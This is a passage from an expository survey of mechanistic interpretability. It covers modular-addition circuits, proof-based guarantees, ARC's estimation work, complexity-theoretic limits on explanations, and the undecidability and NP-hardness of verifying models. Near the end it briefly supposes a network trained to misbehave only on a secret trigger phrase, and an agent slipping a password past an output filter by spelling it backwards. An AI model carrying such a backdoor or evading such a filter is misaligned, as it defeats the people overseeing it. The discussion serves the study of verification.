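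Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a small change in a network's design can lead it to learn a different algorithm for addition modulo 59. A standard transformer learned the method described above, which they named the Clock. The Clock has to multiply values from a by values from b, and attention makes this easier. When they fixed the attention in a second network so that it always gave both inputs equal weight, the network learned a method they named the Pizza.

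The Pizza also starts by placing both numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them. All pairs with the same sum have their halfway points on one line through the centre. The network can therefore find the sum by working out which line the point is closest to, or which slice of the pizza it falls in. The score for each answer is

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)).

The first factor depends on how far apart the inputs are, and shrinks towards zero as they approach opposite sides of the circle. The second factor is the Clock's score.

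A Pizza network should therefore be weakest when its two inputs are opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour dial, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both pairs have their halfway point at the centre, so the network can't distinguish them even though their sums differ. In the example modulo 7, the Pizza network multiplies all the scores for 3 + 5 by 0.62, which leaves the right answer well ahead. For 0 + 3, whose inputs are nearly opposite, it multiplies them by 0.22, which reduces the right answer's lead over its neighbours from 0.38 to 0.08.

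Zhong and colleagues tested this by removing all but one of the circles each network used. The Pizza network's accuracy fell to 33% overall, and to zero for certain distances between the inputs. The Clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the distance. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the reduced Pizza network's scores, while the Clock formula explained only 75%. With all their circles, both networks get every answer right, so nobody could tell them apart by checking their answers.

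When Zhong and colleagues gradually varied the strength of the attention, they found a clear boundary between Pizza and Clock that depended on the network's width. But only about a third of their one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left to analyze later.

An explanation of one network may therefore be wrong about another with the same training data and perfect accuracy. Researchers have to check that the second network uses the same method before they apply the explanation to it. Zhong and colleagues automated this check for the Clock and the Pizza, for example by measuring how much a network's score for the correct answer depends on the distance between the inputs.

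### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) suggested measuring how well we understand a network by how much an explanation helps to prove something about the network. This is a stricter test than finding a formula that fits the network's scores, because a proof has to allow for everything in the network, including whatever the explanation leaves out.

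Their main experiment used 151 small transformers that take four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of inputs. The obvious way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs. This gives the exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of the network, but each extra number in the input multiplies the work by more than 64.

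A single attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as it would give a number one smaller. It then copies the numbers towards the output in proportion to their weights, so the largest usually dominates.

One of the shorter proofs uses only part of this mechanism. In the input 12, 40, 7, 25, for example, 40 is the largest number, and 25 is special because the network produces its answer at the last position. Because the attention head's output is a weighted average of what it copies, Gross and colleagues could show that the network must be right about this input if it is right about two simpler groups of inputs ending in 25, one containing only the numbers 40, 25 and 12 and the other only 40, 25 and 7. The proof therefore only has to cover combinations of three numbers rather than four. It also saves work by reusing intermediate results and assuming the worst-case order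 of the numbers.

Even shorter proofs use the whole mechanism. They treat the attention weights as depending almost entirely on the size of each number and assume the worst case for any departure from that rule, so they don't need to go through the combinations of three.

| Method of proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
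| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |

Shorter proofs give weaker guarantees, but understanding the mechanism can partly make up for this. The 70.2% guarantee depends on a technique for handling sums in which one term barely varies with one of its inputs. The researchers knew where to apply the technique because they knew the mechanism. Without the technique, a proof of about the same length guarantees only 34.9%.

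Researchers can measure how well they understand a network by how much accuracy they can guarantee with a short proof. Proving that the accuracy is at least zero takes one line, and proving the exact figure takes only enough computing time, so neither requires understanding. Gross and colleagues also found that proofs of the same length tended to give better guarantees for networks whose attention followed the size rule more exactly. The guarantee can therefore be used to measure how faithful an explanation is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this measure for any mechanistic explanation, however researchers found the explanation.

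*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used such proofs to compare two explanations of networks trained on a generalisation of modular addition. For one example network, the proof based on one explanation guaranteed 100% accuracy, while the proof based on the other couldn't guarantee any accuracy above 0%. This doesn't show that the second explanation was false, since an explanation can be true but too imprecise to support a stronger guarantee.

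A guarantee about average accuracy also doesn't offer much reassurance if even one wrong output would be a disaster. A network with a guaranteed accuracy of 95.3% could still be wrong on nearly 800,000 of the 17 million inputs, and the proof doesn't identify them.

### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle to short proofs is noise. Suppose a network's output has 10,000 small errors, each either +0.01 or -0.01. If the errors are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and their total is typically about 1. But unless a proof rules out the possibility that all the errors have the same sign, it must allow for a total of 100.

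Gross and colleagues had this problem with the weights that determine attention. The network multiplies together three tables of these weights. Each table is close to a much simpler one, so replacing it introduces only a small error. But the proof allowed for the worst combination of these errors, which was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the guarantee was useless. Multiplying out the original tables avoids the problem but makes the proof longer.

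The researchers suspect that there is often no short, readable explanation of why errors don't build up from one layer to the next. If so, people may be able to predict a network's usual behaviour quite well without being able to guarantee it.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, had similar trouble with the Pizza. Earlier researchers had described what goes into the network's main block of neurons and what comes out, but had confirmed the step in between only by trying every input. Yip and colleagues explained the step itself. Each neuron computes the area of a thin rectangle, and together the rectangles approximate the area under a curve. Leaving aside the Pizza's distance factor, the area is

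∫ ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)),

where φ runs from −π to π and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each neuron has its own value of φ, and the total is proportional to the Clock's score.

This explanation let the researchers use the weights to bound the approximation's error for all inputs. The actual error was 3% to 5%, while the bound was 48% to 70%. The bound is valid but loose, partly because they had no efficient way to account for errors that cancel between neighbouring rectangles.

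They also found that the original account of the Pizza was incomplete. The Pizza formula predicts weak scores for inputs on nearly opposite sides of the circle, but the complete network's scores fitted the Clock formula better. This was because each neuron also had a smaller component with twice the main frequency. Doubling the frequency brings nearly opposite inputs close together, so this component raises the correct answer's score where the main one is weakest. Zhong and colleagues had noticed the extra circles but thought they had little effect on the finished network's predictions. The Pizza formula would have correctly predicted the reduced network's behavior but underestimated the complete network's performance on these inputs.

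More recent work automates part of the search for guarantees. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents algorithms that find circuits in image-processing networks and prove that a circuit agrees with the whole network throughout a continuous region of inputs. This is an advance over ordinary tests, which check only separate points. But the proof doesn't explain how the circuit works, and it doesn't cover inputs outside the region, which the network may also receive.

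### Detail that people could safely ignore

An explanation that leaves out a lot of detail could still support a guarantee if someone proved that the missing detail never matters much. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, hope to do this with renormalisation, a family of methods physicists use to move between detailed and coarse descriptions of a system. Physicists average over the finest details, then adjust the remaining quantities so that the coarser description still gives the right large-scale measurements. Repeating this shows which details matter more at larger scales and which matter less. The process is a more systematic version of merging an automaton's cells into blocks.

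In a language model, a coarse description might cover the topic and the speaker, while a finer one might cover the grammar. Some existing tools already show features at different resolutions. They may find a single "scientist" feature at a coarse setting and separate features for Einstein and Turing at a finer one. Greenspan and colleagues want to know when the finer level can safely be ignored, and to bound how much it could change the result.

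Their paper is a research agenda and doesn't establish such a bound for any trained network. They acknowledge that physicists have obvious measures of scale, such as distance and energy, while researchers would have to discover the right measure for a network. Averaging also conflicts with worst-case guarantees, because a bound would have to cover rare harmful behaviours, which could depend on exactly the details that the average removes.

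### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work by Gross and colleagues, now looks mainly for good estimates instead of proofs. Gabriel Wu's *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024) takes this approach to a network that picks the largest number. By ARC's current standard, an explanation should let someone estimate a network's average behaviour at least as accurately as they could by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation.

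ARC's *Competing with sampling* shows why understanding a network's structure can help estimate the probability of a rare output. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, and each holds with a probability of one in a million. If we can tell from the network's structure that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this directly would take about 10¹⁸ random trials, while estimating the three probabilities separately would take about three million. But the answer depends heavily on the conditions being independent. If some overlooked circumstance caused all three at once, the true probability could be as high as one in a million.

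*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that meets ARC's standard for one class of network. The method starts with the distribution of the inputs and works out, layer by layer, the approximate averages, spreads and correlations of the activations, without running the network on any input. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of random sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. Its advantage was even larger for rare outputs. In some cases, it estimated probabilities to within 30% for events a hundred times rarer than sampling could usefully measure with similar computation.

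These networks had random weights and hadn't learned anything. The method first assumes that activations roughly follow a bell curve, then adds corrections. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, training can make particular, complicated departures from the bell curve much more important, and the method would need a way to identify which ones to track. ARC has since launched a public contest to improve the estimates for random networks.

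For trained networks, the difficulty grows quickly with size. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny networks, some of which report the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The smallest of these has 10 weights and handles sequences of two numbers. ARC's researchers worked out from the weights that for some inputs it compares the two numbers almost evenly, with a mismatch of about one part in 2,048, so it makes mistakes only when the numbers are nearly equal. They calculated an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the rate they measured.

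They also more or less understand a network with 32 weights. They haven't yet managed to understand one with 432 weights, which handles sequences of ten and is right 95.3% of the time. They know roughly what five of its 16 hidden neurons do, and used the idea to build a somewhat larger network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But they can't estimate the trained network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as they can by random testing.

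Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, nevertheless defends a very ambitious version of the standard reply. Christiano (2026) argues in *Returning to ARC* that mathematicians and physicists who find a surprising regularity have almost always eventually explained it, and that neural networks differ from the systems they study only in being more complex. Anyone can measure how often OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves problems of a certain type, but nobody can yet work out that rate by analysing the model. Christiano thinks good explanations of such facts very likely exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them is not much harder than training the network was.

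An algorithm would take one of these explanations as input and produce the predictions. ARC doesn't expect people to read the explanations, and it allows for one as large as the network itself and just as incomprehensible to a human.

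## How short a faithful explanation can be

A network's weights describe it completely, but a person needs a much shorter description. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) compares the length of the weights with how much people can take in. Someone who read English at an ordinary speed, day and night, would get through about 4 billion bits a year. A language model with 7 billion weights is very small by 2026 standards, but even at four bits per weight it comes to 28 billion bits, which would take seven years to read.

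Two recent papers prove theorems about how short that description can get before it stops matching the network. The theorems are based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object.

### The shortest program

Writing out "01" a million times takes two million characters, but one line of code can print them all, so the sequence has low Kolmogorov complexity. A long series of coin flips usually has no pattern to exploit, so the shortest program that prints it has to contain more or less the whole series.

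A program for a function has to give the right output for every input, but it can be much shorter than a table of those outputs. For example, a one-line program can replace a 10,000-entry table showing which of the years from 1 to 10,000 are leap years under the modern rule. The function therefore has low complexity.

The choice of programming language has a limited effect on Kolmogorov complexity. A program in one language will run in another if an interpreter comes with it, so switching languages adds at most the length of the interpreter. That length is fixed, so it hardly matters for very complex objects but can matter a lot for simple ones. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every object, but writing a program that computes a function proves that the function's complexity is no greater than the program's length.

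A network with many weights can compute a simple function. For example, one line of code gives the same answers as the network that learned addition modulo 113. The number of weights sets only an upper limit on how complex the function can be.

The chess program AlphaZero is an extreme case, though neither paper discusses it. It learned by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. If we fix all the random choices in advance, its training program will produce all of its millions of weights, and therefore every move it would make. That program is far shorter than the weights and completely faithful, but nobody could learn from reading it why AlphaZero made a particular move.

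A short description can therefore be useless to a person. Suzuki and Wang accept this and treat shortness as necessary, but not sufficient, for an explanation people can understand. Necessity is enough for an impossibility proof, because if no short explanation exists, no understandable one does either.

### A shorter program must be wrong somewhere

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an AI system as a function f, and an explanation as another function g that approximates f and that people can interpret. Rao's complexity gap theorem concerns explanations that are simpler than the system. Suppose that

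K(g) < K(f) − c,

where K is Kolmogorov complexity and c is a constant that depends only on the machine running the programs. Then g and f give different outputs for at least one input.

The proof is by contradiction. If g matched f on every input, the two would be the same function and have the same shortest program. K(f) would then equal K(g), which contradicts the assumption that K(f) is larger. The proof doesn't need the constant c, and nothing in it is specific to AI.

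Rao then turns the theorem into a trade-off between error and complexity. Let d measure the distance between two outputs. If an explanation's complexity is more than c bits below K(f), its worst error over all inputs is at least

min d(f(x), y), taken over every input x and every wrong output y.

The bound is the smallest possible difference between a right output and a wrong one. For a system that answers yes or no, it means only that the explanation gets at least one input wrong. If outputs can be any real number, there is no smallest difference, so the bound is zero.

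The bound also doesn't grow as the gap in complexity widens. This is a problem for another of Rao's results, that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations humans can interpret and negligible error. The proof relies on the error becoming more than negligible once a system is complex enough.

A case that Rao doesn't consider shows why this needn't happen. Suppose a network answers yes or no to inputs of ten tokens and follows a simple rule, except on 1,000 inputs scattered at random. There are about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs, so listing the exceptions takes nearly 150,000 bits. An explanation that gives only the rule is much shorter than the complete one and is wrong on about one input in 10⁴⁴. The gap theorem correctly implies that the shorter explanation is wrong somewhere, but its average error is negligible by ordinary standards.

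### Most functions have no short description

A different argument shows that simple functions are extremely rare. A yes-or-no function of two bits has four possible inputs and two possible outputs for each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 such functions. Ten bits have 1,024 possible combinations, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ such functions of ten bits.

Now count the descriptions. There are two descriptions of one bit, four of two bits, and so on. Including the empty one, the number of descriptions of at most 500 bits is

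1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2⁵⁰⁰ = 2⁵⁰¹ − 1.

Each description can pick out at most one function, so the share of functions with a description this short is less than 2⁵⁰¹ / 2¹⁰²⁴ = 2⁻⁵²³, or about one in 10¹⁵⁷. A complete table of a function's outputs takes 1,024 bits, so almost none of these functions can be described in even half the length of their tables. This is true whatever language the descriptions are in and however clever their writer is.

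Rao uses the same counting argument to study approximate explanations of random functions, where a coin flip decides the output for each input. According to the theorem as printed, a random function of n input bits almost certainly has no explanation that is both shorter than about 2ⁿ − n bits and right on more than three quarters of inputs.

That claim is too strong. One counterexample is an explanation of a ten-bit function that stores the outputs for 768 of the 1,024 inputs and answers "no" for the other 256. About half of those guesses will be right, so the explanation is wrong on only about an eighth of inputs. It takes 768 bits plus a short program to read them, and the program's length soon becomes insignificant as inputs get longer.

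The mistake is near the end of the proof. Rao multiplies the number of possible explanations, about 2ᵏ for explanations of up to k bits, by the chance that a given one is right on three quarters of inputs. That chance is at most e^(−2ⁿ/8), so the product is small only if k is less than about 0.18 × 2ⁿ, not up to 2ⁿ − n. For ten-bit inputs, the corrected limit is about 170 bits. This is still a strong result, since an explanation a sixth as long as the table almost certainly can't get more than three quarters of the answers right, when guessing would get half.

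Trained networks, however, are not random functions. There are about 2 to the power of 10⁴⁷ yes-or-no functions of ten tokens, and a network with 28 billion bits of weights can compute at most 2 to the power of 28 billion of them, one for each setting of its weights. Every function it can compute therefore belongs to the tiny minority with a description far shorter than its table. We can't use the counting argument to determine how much shorter than its weights a particular trained network's description could be.

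### Suzuki and Wang's four conditions

Suzuki and Wang take into account the task that the AI system has to perform. They prove that if the system performs well in a complex environment, no explanation of it can be both short and completely faithful.

Their strict standard of faithfulness requires an explanation to let a fixed program calculate the probability of every possible output, to any requested precision, because many AI systems produce outputs partly at random. Identifying the system uniquely isn't enough, because then a serial number would count as an explanation.

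Suppose an explanation of how the system responds to an input x is ℓ bits long. If programs are written in bits, the theorem is that, for every output y,

−log₂ Q(y|x) + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c.

Q(y|x) is the probability that the system gives output y when it receives x. The term −log₂ Q(y|x) is 1 bit if this probability is a half and 10 bits if it is 1 in 1,024. Its average over the correct outputs is a standard measure of a language model's performance, and lower values are better.

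The length ℓ is the number of characters in the explanation multiplied by the maximum number of bits per character, which is seven for plain English text. The term 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) counts the extra bits that mark where the explanation ends, only about 33 for an explanation of 100,000 bits.

C(y|x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of y given x, which is the length of the shortest program that produces y when it receives x as input. Suzuki and Wang measure the complexity of the environment by averaging C(y|x) over inputs and their correct outputs. The constant c is the same for every system, input and output.

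The inequality holds because a faithful explanation can serve as part of a program that produces y from x. The explanation can be used to calculate the probability of every output. A standard coding method then gives each output a codeword of about −log₂ Q(y|x) bits, so likely outputs get short codewords. The explanation, the codeword for y and a fixed decoding program are together enough to produce y from x, so their combined length is at least that of the shortest such program.

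If the environment is complex, either the system performs badly or its explanation is long. Suzuki and Wang conclude that developers will usually have to give up complete faithfulness. They recommend explaining the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use, and advise regulators to assume that explanations will always be incomplete.

They name two limitations. The theorem covers only completely faithful explanations, and they leave finding similar limits for partly faithful ones to future work. It also ignores running time, although large models use the same weights many times and so do much more computation than their size suggests. They see little hope of calculating the complexity of a real environment. They hypothesize that real tasks are complex enough, and support this by pointing out that no system generated text well before large language models.

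### How much the inequality rules out

Suzuki and Wang's inequality implies very little for a typical classifier or chatbot, though they don't work out either case.

A program can produce y by containing it, so C(y|x) is at most the length of y plus a small constant. For a yes-or-no output, that is one bit plus the constant. The other constant, c, is negative because it subtracts the lengths of the programs that interpret the explanation and decode the output. The right-hand side is then close to zero or negative, so an explanation of any length satisfies the inequality. Yes-or-no functions can still be hard to explain. Almost all of those with ten-bit inputs have no short description, but the inequality doesn't reflect this because it applies to one input at a time.

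A chatbot's answer of 1,000 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, takes at most about 15,600 bits, or about 2,200 characters of plain text. For an answer of this length, the inequality therefore never requires an explanation longer than about a page, which is short enough for a person to read. Suzuki and Wang note that an explanation covering every input must be at least as long as one for a single input, apart from a constant, but this doesn't raise the required length above a page.

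The constant can weaken the result further because it includes three times the length of the program that interprets explanations. That program could be fairly small if the explanations are in a programming language, but if they are in ordinary English, it would have to process English and might itself be a language model with billions of weights. The constant would then exceed the length of any output a chatbot could write.

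Complexity can also come from pure chance. Suppose the task is to predict 1,000 fair coin flips. Almost every sequence has a complexity of about 1,000 bits, so the environment is complex by Suzuki and Wang's measure. The best possible system gives every sequence the same probability, 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so −log₂ Q(y|x) is 1,000 bits. This term alone meets the bound, so the bound doesn't require a long explanation. "All sequences are equally likely" is short and completely faithful, and the system it describes performs as well as any system could. The four conditions conflict here only if "performs well" requires low uncertainty even when the uncertainty is unavoidable.

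Suzuki and Wang recognise the general problem. They show that the inequality would imply nothing about the length of explanations if they measured the environment by its entropy, the uncertainty that even a perfect predictor would have. They reply with an example in which complexity and entropy differ. If the correct output is always the same long string with no pattern, the entropy is zero, but the complexity can be as high as we like. A system that confidently predicts the string must contain it in some form, and so must a faithful explanation.

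The theorem therefore matters most for facts that are arbitrary but can be known for certain, such as telephone numbers. A million random ten-digit numbers take about 33 million bits to store, and a completely faithful explanation of a system that stores them must include every one. Large language models have memorised an enormous number of arbitrary facts, so a completely faithful explanation of one would very probably be too long for a person to read in full.

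People don't always need to read an explanation from beginning to end. Suzuki and Wang assume that an explanation can't be interpretable if it is too long, whatever it contains. They consider the objection that a long explanation might be very regular, and reply that a short one could then replace it. Their reply doesn't address long explanations that are well organised. Nobody has read all the code of a modern operating system, yet programmers can find the part they need and understand it.

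### Trading precision for length

Explanations can become much shorter if they are allowed to be slightly wrong. This is true even of random functions, which are the hardest to describe. Rao connects the trade-off to rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with how far a message can be compressed if some errors are acceptable. For a random yes-or-no function of ten bits, its standard formula gives a shortest length of about

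1,024 × (1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)) bits,

where e is the share of inputs on which the explanation is wrong. Leaving out the fixed program that reads the description, the results are:

| Share of inputs wrong | Approximate shortest length in bits |
|---|---|
| None | 1,024 |
| 1% | 940 |
| 5% | 730 |
| 10% | 540 |
| 25% | 190 |
| 50% | 0 |

Accepting mistakes on one input in ten nearly halves the length of the explanation. If the function has some structure, the explanation can be shortened far more. For instance, "every year divisible by four" leaves out most of the leap-year rule but is still right for 99.25% of years.

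Rao also estimates the length of approximate explanations for functions that vary smoothly. The method divides the space of inputs into small cells and records one value for each. Suppose each input lies between 0 and 1, the output changes by at most one unit per unit of distance, and an error of 0.1 is acceptable. Then 64 cells are enough for two inputs, but ten inputs take about a trillion. Rao sees this growth as one reason systems with many inputs are hard to explain.

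The calculation shows only that a table of this size is sufficient. Some smooth functions do need descriptions that grow this quickly, but a function that averages its inputs is just as smooth, and one line describes it exactly however many inputs it has. Rao also points out that real data may vary in far fewer ways than the number of inputs suggests. If each data point has 1,000 measurements but the data lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, the number of cells grows as if there were only ten inputs.

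An explanation can also be shorter if it covers only inputs close to a particular one. When the region is so small that the output hardly changes, a single number is enough. Rao argues that explanations stay very short for larger regions too, but the proof omits the space needed to store the different values that a larger region requires.

The length of an explanation depends on how precise it has to be, so asking whether someone has explained a network makes little sense without saying how precisely. Dmitry Vaintrob writes in *Dmitry's Koan* that there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision".

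Vaintrob describes two absurd extremes. At one, researchers could predict the next word from counts of how often each sequence of up to three or four words occurs. This crude method achieves most of the reduction in loss between an untrained network and a large modern language model. But nobody would accept the counts as an explanation of the model, and even very small language models predict text better. Most of what makes a model impressive comes from the last part of the reduction, so saying "this explains 90% of the loss" can be very misleading. At the other extreme, an explanation would have to account for all the noise the network picked up in training.

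It isn't obvious where to stop in between. Networks often have spare capacity and can use it to memorise individual training examples, with each memorised example improving the loss slightly. Vaintrob imagines a quotation from obscure fan fiction that appears a few dozen times on the internet. A circuit that memorises it is useful to the network, but a sensible explanation would include only the fact that the network has memorised many such quotations, not the circuit for each one.

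Vaintrob proposes that researchers deliberately choose a level of precision, then check whether their finding also holds in a weaker version of the network whose loss matches that level, such as a copy saved earlier in training. In the discussion below *Dmitry's Koan*, Vaintrob compares another method to a dial that adds noise to the weights. Turning it up would first remove the circuits that reduce the loss least for the length of their description. But Vaintrob expected most circuits to fade gradually, so there may be no setting that keeps the important ones and removes the rest.

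Neither the complexity gap theorem nor Suzuki and Wang's inequality limits how short an explanation can be if it answers only one question. "This network never reveals the password" takes one line to state, however long the network's complete description is. The evidence for that claim may be much longer. As with Gross and colleagues' proofs, its length depends on what it has to establish and how well researchers understand the mechanism, as well as on the function's complexity.

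Even very rare misbehaviour can take little space to describe. Suppose a developer has trained a network to misbehave only when it receives one particular phrase of ten tokens. An explanation that omits the phrase would pass almost any test of average accuracy. Including the phrase would make the explanation faithful and add only about 156 bits, or roughly 22 characters, but someone would first have to find the phrase.

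## Whether the answers can be computed

Testing every ten-token phrase to find the one that triggers misbehaviour could take 10⁴⁷ runs, and there may or may not be a much faster method. Complexity theory deals with questions like this one, which a program can answer eventually but perhaps not in a practical amount of time. Computability theory deals with questions that no program can answer in every case, however long it runs. Critics of interpretability have drawn on both, and the results from complexity theory are more serious.

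### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will finish or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case.

Suppose there were such a program, H. We could then write another program, D, that takes a program's code as input and uses H to check whether that program would halt if given its own code. D runs forever if H's answer is "halts", and halts if H's answer is "runs forever". If we give D its own code, it does the opposite of H's answer, so H is wrong about D, which contradicts our assumption.

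Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to nearly every question about what programs do. If some programs have a certain property of input-output behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of whether a program adds one to any number it receives.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof, which turns the halting problem into a question of this kind. For any program P and input w, we can write a new program that runs P on w, ignores the result, and then adds one to its own input. The new program adds one if P halts on w, and otherwise never outputs anything. A method that could always tell whether a program adds one would therefore solve the halting problem.

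Rice's theorem appears to limit interpretability, because "never reveals the password" is also a property that some systems have and others lack. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) conclude from the theorem that no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. They call a model aligned if its outputs pass some test of what people want. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* makes a more recent argument from the same theorem.

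### Where the argument fails

The proof of Rice's theorem needs a program that can run any other program for any length of time. A neural network can't do this in a single pass, because it carries out a fixed amount of arithmetic and then stops. It also has a maximum input length, so the number of possible inputs is finite. Any question about its outputs is therefore decidable, which means that some procedure can always answer it. One such procedure is to run the network on every possible input.

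The theorem doesn't apply, but checking every possible input instead is infeasible. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different inputs of 1,000 tokens, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Rice's theorem becomes relevant again when a model runs in a loop. An AI agent can write notes and files, run programs, and read the results before deciding what to do next. With unlimited time and memory, such a system could carry out any computation. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) describes the consequences for recurrent networks, an older design that carries a memory from each token to the next. If these networks can simulate any program, no method can always tell whether two of them define the same language model, or always find the text to which a given network assigns the highest probability.

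The theorem assumes unlimited memory, but real systems have limited memory. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ possible states, so if it runs for more than 2ⁿ steps without new input or randomness, it must return to an earlier state and repeat itself for ever. Its behaviour is therefore decidable in principle, but one kilobyte of memory already allows about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states, which is too many to check one by one, so the limit on memory makes little practical difference.

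Even where Rice's theorem applies, it rules out only a method that works for every program. As *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out, someone may still be able to settle the question for a particular program. The reader of the faulty leap-year program, for example, could prove exactly how often it was wrong.

Designers can also choose systems with properties that are easy to prove. Suppose an operator passes everything an agent writes through a short program that blocks any message containing a password. We can be certain that no message that gets through will contain the password, whatever the agent computes, though the agent might still reveal it by spelling it backwards.

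Melo and colleagues recommend something similar. They want developers to build alignment into a system's architecture instead of checking for it afterwards, and to use only systems that are guaranteed to halt. But even if a system always halts, its behavior can be undecidable when inputs can be of any length. For example, suppose a program takes a number n, runs P on w for n steps, and outputs "bad" if P has halted by then and "good" if it hasn't. This program always halts, but it outputs "bad" for some n exactly when P halts on w, so no method can always tell whether a program of this kind ever outputs "bad". Limiting the length of inputs as well makes the question decidable, but there may again be too many inputs to try.

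### Problems that take too long

Trying every subset of n neurons takes 2ⁿ steps, or about 10³⁰ for only 100 neurons, so the practical question is whether a much faster method exists. Computer scientists usually count a problem as tractable if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, which means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³.

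For many problems, checking a solution is easy but finding one seems hard. Suppose we want to know whether a large group contains 20 people who are all friends with one another. If somebody names 20 people, we can quickly check them, but finding them may take a very long search. The class NP consists of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" has a proof that we can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would give us one for every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem that is also in NP, such as the problem about friends, is called NP-complete.

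Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. This belief is the conjecture P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems that have polynomial-time methods. The conjecture remains unproved, and complexity papers from 2026 still assume it. All the hardness results below depend on it or on closely related conjectures, but Turing's and Rice's results do not.

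An NP-hard problem may have a good approximate solution. If the smallest circuit for some behaviour has 100 neurons, researchers might accept a method that always finds one with at most 110. Some NP-hard problems have approximation methods with guarantees like this, and others provably don't.

### Explaining a single decision

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, used these ideas to test the common belief that simple models are easier to explain than neural networks. They imagined a journal that lets a machine reject papers. A rejected author might want to know the smallest change that would have led to acceptance. The author might instead want a sufficient reason, a set of facts about the paper that guarantees rejection whatever else the paper contains, such as having more than ten pages in small type. The author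 might also want to know what share of papers with certain features the machine accepts.

They studied these questions for three kinds of model. A decision diagram is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, similar to a decision tree. A perceptron gives each feature a number of points and accepts the paper if the total is high enough. A multilayer perceptron is a network with layers of neurons between the input and the output.

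| Question | Decision diagram | Perceptron | Multilayer perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a small change that reverses the decision? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Is there a small sufficient reason? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Harder than NP-complete |
| Is a proposed reason sufficient? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | About as hard as NP-complete |
| How many inputs with certain features does the model accept? | Polynomial time | Harder than NP-complete | Harder than NP-complete |

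The smallest change is easy to find for a perceptron because each feature adds the same amount to the score whatever the other features are. We can reverse the features that contribute most to the decision. This method fails for a multilayer perceptron because the effect of one feature can depend on all the others.

The results broadly support the common belief. A fast method can closely approximate the number of accepted inputs for a perceptron but not for a multilayer perceptron, a difference the table doesn't show. Barceló and colleagues also found that, under a further conjecture, the smallest change is harder to find in networks with 36 layers than in networks with six, at least if the weights aren't too precise.

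But the table also shows that a model can be understandable even when some questions about it are hard to compute. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for decision trees, which people can read from top to bottom. The authors don't claim that complexity is the right measure of interpretability, and they list their focus on the worst case as a limitation.

### Finding the smallest circuit

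Unlike the questions above, questions about circuits require looking inside the model. In *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) considered whether a multilayer perceptron contains a circuit of at most a given size that produces the network's output by itself, with every other neuron removed. They proved that deciding this is NP-hard, whether the circuit has to match the network on one known input or on all inputs.

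Their proof turns the problem about friends into a problem about circuits. Suppose there are six friendships among five people, and we want to know whether any three of them are all friends with each other. We can build a network of 13 neurons, with one for each person, one for each friendship, one for the input and one for the output. Each friendship neuron is active only if the neurons for both friends are active. The output is "yes" if at least three friendship neurons are active.

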